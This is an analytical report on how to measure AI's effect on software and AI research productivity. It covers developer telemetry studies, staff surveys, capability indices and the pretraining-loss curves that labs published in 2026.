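In a safety report, a company benefits from seeming to have automated less. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but thought the staff survey behind it showed little, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR says the surveys in the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 system cards had fewer than 20 respondents, so each answer counted for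 more than five percentage points. Google DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration also appeared in a safety report. That is no reason to think the finding false, but it is weaker evidence than if the company had told investors the same thing.

Outside review helps only as far as the company lets reviewers publish. When METR assessed Anthropic's research pace in October 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. The reason is plausible, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and share its highest-level conclusions. But readers can't check how METR reached its estimate of roughly 2x.

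Data covering many firms, whether or not they publicised their results, suggest how much this selection may matter. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers with AI tools raised their coding activity by up to 180% but their software releases by only 30%, so a firm that wanted to report a large gain could choose the first figure. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms and found that coding agents raised lines of code added by 30% but completed work items by no more than 12%. These firms all appear in the records of one engineering analytics platform, so they may be unusually keen on measurement, but they were not included because they had announced good results.

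## Use telemetry and staff surveys

Randomised trials are getting harder to run, but telemetry can cover thousands of people over months or years without anyone having to give up AI. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) give a further reason for Microsoft to rely on it. If the company took Copilot away from a random group of its engineers, the trial would measure the effect of losing a familiar tool, and some of those engineers would switch to another one.

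Telemetry shows who uses AI, for what, and how much those people produce. It doesn't show how much they would have produced without AI, and colleagues who don't use it are a poor comparison group. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where early adopters were opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they had used any AI tool, a gap of nearly two standard deviations. A simple comparison of users with non-users would have wrongly attributed that existing gap to AI.

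### Comparing developers with themselves

The better studies compare each developer's output before and after adoption, then use people who adopted later, or never, to estimate what would have happened anyway. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 15 after adopting an agent, while colleagues who haven't adopted it go from 8 to 10 because the whole company is preparing a big release. The adopter's output has risen by 50% and the colleagues' by 25%, so the estimated effect is 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2, a gain of 20%.

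With many developers and many months, researchers estimate the same thing with an equation such as

ln(y) = α + τ + β·A

Here y is the number of pull requests a developer opens in a month. α is a constant for each developer, which accounts for lasting differences such as skill. τ is a constant for each month, which accounts for events that affect everyone. A is 1 in months when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect of AI. A 20% gain corresponds to a β of about 0.18.

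The method assumes that adopters' output would have moved in parallel with everyone else's if they hadn't adopted. This assumption fails if people pick up an agent just as their work changes. If the developer in the example had just moved to a project with lots of small, easy changes, the project would account for part of the 20%. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved in parallel before adoption, which would make the assumption more believable but wouldn't prove it. They can also run a placebo test, which applies the same method to something that shouldn't have an effect.

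Heilman and colleagues followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks of 2025 and compared each engineer's weeks with Copilot to their weeks without it. For the same number of hours in the code editor and the browser, engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light Copilot use, 39% more with moderate use and 41% more with heavy use.

As a placebo test, Heilman and colleagues repeated the analysis using the Copilot features in Word, Excel and Teams instead of Copilot for coding. Use of those features had almost no relation to pull requests, so the 41% doesn't simply reflect weeks in which an engineer felt energetic and tried every AI tool. An engineer's Copilot use also barely predicted how many pull requests their teammates completed, which makes a shared deadline an unlikely explanation. The result also held when they checked whether engineers were splitting their work into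 smaller pieces or choosing easier types of task.

The kind of work engineers do could still explain part of the link between Copilot use and pull requests. An engineer who spends a week designing a system will probably prompt Copilot less and finish fewer pull requests than in a week of bug fixing, however good the tool is. The adjustment for coding hours removes some of that difference, but probably not all.

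### Estimates from 3.6% to 109%

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, had no usage logs, so they built a classifier to recognise AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code). Their examples of human code came mostly from 2018, before capable coding models existed. For matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second write new code from the description. Given a random AI function and a random human one, the classifier rates the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

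The version published in *Science*, Daniotti et al. (2026), applied the classifier to five million Python functions by about 160,000 developers in six countries. By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of the functions that US developers contributed to open-source projects. The researchers also compared each US developer's commits per quarter at different levels of AI use, and found that going from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. The 2025 preprint had estimated a 2.4% increase for nearly the same level of use.

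An AI code share of 29% alongside an output gain of 3.6% suggests that code share is a poor measure of speed-up, though the 3.6% is probably an underestimate. Classifier errors make a developer's measured AI use vary even when real use doesn't, which weakens the measured link to output. The estimates grew substantially when Daniotti and colleagues corrected for these errors. Their data also end before coding agents became common.

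*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies the agents and is the source of the 180% and 30% figures that MIT Sloan reported. It combines public GitHub activity with Microsoft's private records for more than 100,000 developers. By 2025 many developers who looked like non-users were probably using AI without it showing in the data, so the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, work alongside the developer.

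| Weekly output | Autocomplete (2022) | Interactive agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects contributed to | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The gains shrink between lines of code and releases (versions of a program published for others to use) because the later steps still depend on people. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (zero would mean no substitution at all). Under that estimate, even an unlimited supply of code could raise the output of the next step by a factor of at most (1 − θ)^(−1/3), where θ is the weight of code in that step. This limit is 1.26x when θ is a half. The formula holds human effort fixed at every other step, so it omits any gain from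 people moving the hours they save on coding into review.

Developers who adopted Docker, a software-packaging tool unrelated to AI, made 23% more commits when measured by the same method. Docker may help, but some of that gain probably comes from people adopting new tools when they are about to be busy. Some of the study's 109% gain may have the same cause.

The averages also give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The least active quarter of developers gained 217% from interactive agents and the most active quarter 62%. Engineers at an AI laboratory are probably closer to the most active quarter.

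### Inside companies

Company records remove much of the guesswork about who uses AI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft's rollout of two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. They looked at engineers who used either tool in the first full week of January, and used data on colleagues who never used them to estimate how many pull requests those engineers would have merged without the tools. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than that estimate (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect, as expected.

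Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot inside their code editors for years, so the 24% is a gain over older AI tools, and the total gain from AI should be larger. The study found that engineers who used only Copilot CLI gained about 25% in the weeks they used it, and engineers who used only Claude Code gained about 11%. These figures aren't a ranking of the tools, because engineers may give them different tasks and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has probably fitted Copilot CLI better to its own systems.

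He, Agarwal and colleagues studied records for 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. Little changed when the target was announced. A developer's count rose by about 12% on first using AI and kept rising with further use, to about 1.5x. The company-wide figure approached 2x in April 2026, by which time the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

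The added pull requests were larger than before and included more features and bug fixes, which suggests that engineers did not meet the target just by splitting their changes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was much larger in repositories created since 2022 than in older ones, where it was barely visible. That fits METR's first trial, in which experts working on old projects got slower with AI.

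The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He, Agarwal and colleagues consider their result an upper bound for the industry. It may not be one for an AI lab, which has the same advantages and often newer models.

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied Cursor's agent. LeadDev reports that organisations using it merged 39% more pull requests, with no significant rise in reverts (undoing earlier changes). The study compared 24 organisations with only eight others, so one unusual company among the eight could change the result substantially. Nearly two-thirds of first messages to the agent asked it to write code. More experienced developers were more likely to ask for a plan or an explanation.

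Sarkar later worked with Cursor on a study of 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026, which Melas-Kyriazi describes in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*. According to Demirer and colleagues, developers sent Cursor's agent 44% more messages each week after Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were released late in 2025, and the increase was greatest for complex tasks. The increase shows that developers wanted more from the agent, but it doesn't measure how much more work they finished.

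Knowing whether each new model raises the gain would help a forecaster. Demirer and colleagues found that the extra commits from the first users of Claude Code rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. He, Agarwal and colleagues looked for a jump after three releases, including Opus 4.5, and found no clear difference. Their logs don't record which model each developer used, and staff took up new models some time after release, which would make a jump harder to see. Still, the two results leave unclear how much of the growth comes from better models and how much from people learning to use them.

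The evidence on experience is also unsettled. Daniotti and colleagues found that the gain came entirely from senior developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%, while beginners used AI more but had no measurable gain. Cui and colleagues found larger gains for less experienced developers in their trials, and the company with the target saw similar gains at every level of seniority. Forecasters therefore have little basis for adjusting an average gain to account for a laboratory's unusually senior staff.

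### Agents that leave no public mark

Many studies of GitHub count AI use only when it leaves a visible sign. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts the names of its branches (working copies of the code) with its own name. Claude Code reads a configuration file called CLAUDE.md, which many projects keep in their public code, and by default adds a line to each commit that names Claude as co-author. Searching for these signs gives large samples, but as Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out, it counts anyone who leaves no sign as a non-user, including people who switched the signature off or work in private.

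Demirer and colleagues used GitHub's internal records to measure how much this misses. In November 2025, public signs identified only 24.2% of the people using agents that work autonomously. Those people did about 73% of their agent work in public, so the signs covered most of it but none of the other users' agent work.

Undercounting also shrinks the measured effect of AI. Suppose 400 of 1,000 developers use agents, which raise their output by 50%. A researcher identifies 97 of them from public signs and compares those 97 with the other 903, but 303 of the 903 also use agents. The comparison group's output is then about 17% higher than it would be without AI, so the measured gain is 28% instead of 50%. Researchers can avoid this by matching adopters with developers from a year earlier, but this works only if nothing else changed much over the year.

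Total activity has no such gaps, but it is harder to interpret. Anthropic notes that GitHub recorded roughly one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of about 14 billion a year. Agents must account for much of the rise. But a commit has no fixed size, and an agent that saves its work every few minutes can produce dozens of commits while completing one change.

### Review time, rework and defects

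Extra code takes time later if someone has to check, fix or undo it. Evidence from 2026 on this extra work is mixed. At the company with the target, pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months, automated reviewers were covering more pull requests than people were, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. But the rates of reverts and of fixes after merging stayed flat.

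A flat number of reverts could mean that automated review works, or that problems take longer to surface than the study lasted. Reverts also count only the mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo, so they miss designs that will slow down later projects.

Records from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, suggest the opposite. *Vibe Coding* reports that by May 2026 its panel covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than the gains. Bugs per developer would rise even if quality stayed the same, since each developer is producing more. The rise in incidents per pull request is more worrying because that measure already accounts for the extra volume. Faros has a commercial interest in reporting these problems, since its software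 helps companies find them, and its data don't separate the effect of AI from other changes.

An earlier study found that quality problems can cancel the gain. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had added a configuration file for Cursor with 1,380 matched projects that hadn't. In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which inspects code for likely faults without running it, rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. The researchers estimate that these problems slowed later work.

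Half of those projects had three contributors or fewer, and most adopted Cursor by March 2025, so the result may not carry over to a large company with 2026 agents. At Microsoft the gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a fall small enough to be chance. Murphy-Hill and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies partly to better tools. They also suggest that a project's average falls as less enthusiastic contributors start using the tool, which can't happen in a study that follows the same people. But four months is a short time for poor code to reduce the gain.

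Anthropic offers one figure on how far AI can check its own work. It ran an automated Claude reviewer on past changes to its code and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a useful share, since Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs. The figure doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, and each of those takes an engineer's time.

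### Counting successful sessions

Logs of conversations with an agent record what the person was trying to do, which repositories do not. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified the work in each transcript, and Anthropic checked the labels against automatic logs. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as writing or changing code. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

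Anthropic measured success in several ways. For judged success, the model rates from the transcript whether the person achieved their aim. Verified success also requires hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matches the work or the user's explicit confirmation. Among people in software jobs, 34% of the sessions that produced code were verified successes, and the model rated 89% at least partly successful.

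The right figure for a forecaster is probably between the two. A script that works perfectly may leave no hard evidence if the user runs it elsewhere and doesn't report back, while a partial success may need an hour of repairs. Neither figure shows whether the code was used afterwards or how long the person would have taken without Claude.

Success also varied with the user's knowledge of the subject. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, the verified success rate was 15% for people the model rated as novices and 28% to 33% for those it rated as intermediate or better. However, the model rated expertise and success from the same transcript. It counted frequent corrections of Claude by the user as a sign of expertise, and frequent corrections of the user by Claude as a sign of inexperience, so the way a session went could have influenced both ratings.

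Changes over time are hard to interpret because the sessions changed. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months, and the estimated value of an average session rose by 27%. The analysis also leaves out sessions that ran without a person present, which Anthropic says are a substantial part of all use.

Anthropic's figure for its own staff is much higher. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended work, up from about 26% six months earlier. In this kind of work, the problem has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. A Claude model judged these sessions too, and counted a session as a success only if Claude clearly did the job without needing correction.

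The scoring rule is strict in one respect, because a single correction makes a session a failure. But the judge is given only the session, so if an engineer accepts a plausible explanation for a crash and finds out the next day that it was wrong, the session may still count as a success. The rise in the success rate is better evidence than its level, because a lenient judge would probably have been just as lenient six months earlier. Even so, the rate could also rise because engineers learn which problems Claude handles well, and Anthropic notes that changes in workload can move it in the short term. The 76% success rate also leaves out the time engineers spend checking the successful sessions, which they can't skip while about one session in four fails.

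### Lines per engineer at Anthropic

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because lines measure quantity, not quality. The company also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

The baseline is also unclear. Elsewhere in the same article, Anthropic says current output is 8x the average for 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer was flat through 2024 and then climbed, so current output can't be exactly 8x both the 2024 level and the five-year average. If engineers merged 100 lines a day through 2024 and 200 a day in 2025, the average would be 120, and 800 lines a day would be 8x the 2024 level but 6.7x the average.

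If each engineer now merges 8 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged then, when people wrote nearly all the code. Engineers who mostly direct and review are unlikely to be typing more than they did in 2024, so much of the remainder is probably auto-generated code, or code by Claude that Anthropic's attribution system missed.

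Anthropic has also reported 67% more merged pull requests per engineer per day, from an earlier stage of Claude Code's adoption. This figure and the 8x figure for lines of code are close to what Demirer and colleagues found for interactive agents on GitHub, which was about 8.4 times as many lines and 65% more pull requests. The similarity is partly coincidence, since Anthropic's figures come from different dates and its engineers are full-time professionals. But on GitHub the increase in lines came with only 20% more releases, so Anthropic's 8x is compatible with a fairly modest gain in finished work.

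Some of the new code also comes from what METR calls Cadillac tasks. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That estimate may be right, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the work for that long, so it would be wrong to count the fixes as four years of labour saved.

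### What staff estimate

In March 2026, Anthropic polled research staff on how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would produce without access to any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless. The median answer was about 4x. Anthropic describes the method in section 2.3.5 of the Claude Opus 4.7 system card.

The last part of the question matters because it excludes Cadillac tasks, such as a dashboard that someone would never have built by hand. "Output" is vaguer, since a researcher who runs four times as many experiments but learns only twice as much could answer 4x or 2x.

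Anthropic doesn't say how far below 4x it expects the true figure to be. It suspects that many respondents didn't think carefully about the wording or their own biases, and it cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. It still considers the result plausible, partly because it fits the rise in lines of code. That rise is weak support, since respondents see how much code they and their colleagues merge and may base their estimates on it.

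A poll of 130 people improves on Anthropic's earlier surveys of fewer than 20, but a larger sample doesn't correct a mistake that most respondents share. To compare their work with and without AI, respondents have to remember working without it, and that memory is fading. One Anthropic employee said in spring 2026 that they had last written code themselves about five months earlier.

METR's survey of technical workers found lower gains, of 1.4x to 2x, but respondents were estimating the value of their work. Value should rise less than quantity if AI mostly adds less important tasks. The respondents also weren't all researchers at a laboratory with early access to the best models. These differences could explain the gap even if both groups judged their own gains accurately.

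*Evolving with AI* (2026) compares survey answers with logs. In the survey, 82.3% of respondents said that AI coding tools had increased their productivity. In the logs, the number of characters that AI users typed rose by 587 a month, against 75 for non-users. The logs are only weak support for the survey answers, because typing is a poor measure of productivity. It is also getting worse, since an engineer who hands a whole job to an agent types almost nothing. By this measure, the heaviest AI users of 2026 would look like the least productive.

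Staff estimates of speed-up are also hard to interpret when developers do other work while an agent runs, a problem METR had too. Murphy-Hill and colleagues collected 609 responses from people who had attended a Microsoft event on coding agents. One senior developer said that a coding assignment often took five to ten clarifying prompts and several more to deal with errors, with a wait of 10 to 15 minutes each time, which can add up to two hours or more. The developer still found the agent useful because they could do reviews and attend meetings while waiting, so any speed-up they reported would depend on whether they counted the waiting time.

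## Check whether AI progress itself has sped up

Trials, logs and surveys measure the work that goes into AI research. A forecaster can check those measurements against how fast the resulting models improve. If AI makes a laboratory's researchers several times as productive, its models should start improving faster, after allowing for growth in computing power and staff. If they don't, either the productivity figure is wrong or AI sped up steps that weren't holding the research back. Under Amdahl's law, the slow steps limit the total gain, so speeding up other steps may do little.

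### How far the trend should bend

Models improve partly because laboratories train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find ways to get more out of the same amount. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this second part, software progress, as a fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Multiplying software progress by the growth in computing power gives the growth in "effective" computing power.

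Suppose that every year a laboratory triples its training computing power and its software becomes three times as efficient. The table compares two ways its progress could speed up.

| | Computing power, per year | Software efficiency, per year | Effective computing power, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3x | 3x | 9x |
| AI doubles the pace of software research | 3x | 9x | 27x |
| The laboratory buys chips faster, with no help from AI | 9x | 3x | 27x |

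If capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective computing power, either change makes it rise 1.5x as fast. Doubling research speed therefore less than doubles the pace of capability gains, and you can't tell from the models alone whether AI or the extra chips caused the speed-up.

The size of the expected bend also depends on how much software was already contributing to progress. Epoch AI finds that the computing power needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. Some of its estimates could shift by close to an order of magnitude under different statistical assumptions. If the software in the example had been improving tenfold a year, doubling the pace of research would make capability rise 1.68 times as fast.

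A steady trend doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing, either. Suppose improvements get harder to find, so that a laboratory needs 1.5 times as much research effort each year to keep its pace. If it keeps that pace while its staff grows by a factor of 1.2, something else, possibly AI, must supply the remaining factor of 1.25.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind has published both sides of this comparison. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives the main coding figures from DeepMind's October safety report. AI writes more than 75% of production code, and the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, so agents handled about 12% more or less alone.

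Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration, though some components of AI R&D were becoming automated while people remained involved. A forecaster who saw only the first two figures would have expected research to be much faster. Part of Google's evidence was an internal index of model capability. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the index had risen at a steady rate, and Google credited the above-trend score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

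A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number, so that it can keep rising after models have saturated the older ones. The best-known public example, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), draws on 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. A common way to build one is item response theory, a method from educational testing, which fits an equation such as

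ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(C − D)

Here p is the share of a benchmark that a model solves, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 solves 50% of a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and 27% of one with a difficulty of 150. A model with a capability of 150 solves 73% of the first benchmark and 50% of the second. Because both models were tested on both benchmarks, the fit can place them on one scale, and researchers can add a harder benchmark later without starting again.

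Each ten points on this scale multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so when the index rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially. "Steady" means that this growth has continued at the same rate.

An index can also look steady in the first months of an acceleration. Suppose it normally rises 15 points a year and individual models score within about three points of the trend. If progress speeds up by 1.5x, the index will be 3.75 points above the old trend after six months, which is hard to tell from ordinary scatter. After a year it will be 7.5 points above, which is fairly clear. Google's finding is therefore good evidence against a large speed-up lasting a year or more, but weak evidence against a moderate one that began in the summer of 2026.

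Argon's above-trend score could reflect the start of an acceleration or one unusually large training run. Google knows how much computing power it used, so its explanation deserves some weight, and outsiders could test it if the company published the amount. If doubling the computing power added three index points and Argon scored five points above the trend, Google would have needed about 3.2 times as much computing power as the trend assumed to explain the whole gap. If the increase was smaller, the rest of the gap could come from better software, some of which AI may have helped to write.

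### What Google DeepMind's chief said in November

On 29 November, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The News International links this to a faster launch schedule, with four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November.

Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of faster progress. A lab can finish several sizes of one model together and release them one by one. A company like Alphabet, which plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in a year, can also afford to train more models at once.

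Kavukcuoglu's statement could be consistent with the October finding. The safety report's coding figures stop in September, and AI use was rising so fast that the situation may have changed by late November. He may also have meant the automated components that the report describes, which could be a major factor in many improvements without making the whole process significantly faster. He made the claim in an interview, without new index figures, at a time when investors and customers like to hear that AI is improving itself. The October finding is the better evidence for the period it covers because it is based on a measured trend.

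### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of output record in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that labs should compare models by how well they predict text. He wrote that publishing the company's own measurements gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood.

The measure covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

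L = −(1/N) Σ ln(pᵢ)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10%, the three terms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.07. Better predictions give a lower loss.

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

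*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's strongest model, which is unreleased. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and METR's estimates range from about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

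A faster fall in loss is surprising because standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in computing power removes a constant fraction of the loss above some floor. With a floor of 0.5 and a fraction of 20%, three successive tenfold increases would take the loss from 0.90 to 0.82, 0.76 and 0.70, with a smaller gain each time. To make the loss fall several times as fast, OpenAI must have increased its effective computing power much faster than before, through more chips, better methods or both.

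### Was 2026 fast, or were the years before it slow?

The sevenfold ratio compares 2026 with an average over more than three years, and progress in those years was uneven. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so the loss fell by 0.08 between them in at most 15 months. That rate, at least 0.064 a year, is about three times the average that METR fitted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and a large fall from GPT-5.3 onwards.

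Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model from early 2025, so OpenAI had already nearly matched a 2026 model's loss by using more computing power.

*gw's Shortform* (2026) offers an explanation of the 2026 break that doesn't involve AI speeding up research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then had spare computing power and a backlog of tested ideas, so it could train several larger models in quick succession. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, which fits the five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2. gw calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

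This explanation accounts for both the plateau and the break, while a sudden contribution from AI would explain only the break. But AI could still have helped to clear the backlog, for example by writing the code that made a larger run possible. The two explanations differ mainly in their predictions for 2027. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow once it has used up the old ideas and the spare chips. If AI was driving the fall, the fall should stay fast or get faster.

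Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That would be a stronger effect than any he attributes to AI in the 2026 data.

Some of the curve's shape may also come from the measurement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and GPT-4o used another. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. Suppose a model's total loss on a text is 900, and the old tokenizer splits the text into 1,000 tokens, for an average loss of 0.90 per token. If the new one splits it into 900, the average rises to 1.00, even though the model predicts the text equally well. Such a change in 2024 could have made the plateau look flatter than it was. It couldn't explain a break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

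The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and contains only code. Raschka suggests that some pretraining gains may come from choosing how much code to include in the training data. If a lab raised that share, its models' loss would fall faster on code than on other text, and the chart would overstate the general improvement.

### What the loss misses

After pretraining, laboratories use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on tasks and rewards it for good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf. He wrote that the loss is an excellent research tool and that laboratories can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. According to Techkoll, he added that large-scale reinforcement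 learning had produced big gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. The o3 model was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who followed only the loss would have missed one of the largest advances of the period.

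Pachocki acknowledges this limitation. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four problems he names: laboratories' figures are hard to compare, the loss isn't tied to evaluations that anybody can act on, it ignores advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows its floor. They add that companies could game the loss. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z. So far no company has had much reason to distort its record, but that would change if laboratories adopted Pachocki's proposal to set common limits based partly on the loss.

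Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A smaller bend for Anthropic, whose loss never stalled, is roughly what gw's explanation would predict.

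### Where the capability indices bend

Neither ECI nor METR's own index shows a break in February 2026, although the capability of finished models might be expected to jump then if the loss began to fall several times as fast. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning. Progress in that ability could have raised the indices while the loss stayed flat, and the balance between the two has shifted over time. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, and METR reviews such notes less than its reports.

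The indices did speed up, but earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures against a straight trend from 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including ECI and METR's time horizons. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

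nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that the writer has kept adding to since 2024, splits the ECI trend by company. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The frontier as a whole never sped up twice, since that would have made it four times as fast as the original trend.

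| Series | When it bent | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, capability index | Mid-to-late 2024 | About 2x |
| Anthropic, capability index | Late 2025 | About 2x |
| OpenAI, pretraining loss | February 2026 | About 7x (range 4x to 10x) |
| Anthropic, pretraining loss | 2026 | Faster, but less clearly |
| Google DeepMind, internal capability index | No bend | Argon above trend |

Coding agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with that year's break, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's similar later break shouldn't also come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted a year or so after OpenAI. If AI assistance is supposed to be the cause, this is a serious challenge to METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. METR wrote that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both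 its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them.

A second interpretation attributes less of the speed-up to AI. METR had argued that a one-off jump was not the whole explanation for the rise in capability scores of Anthropic's models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fit the data well. dprkay expected a jump from the larger model and a moderate acceleration from using it inside the company. But the chart has few points, and a line whose jump and slope can both be adjusted will fit them easily.

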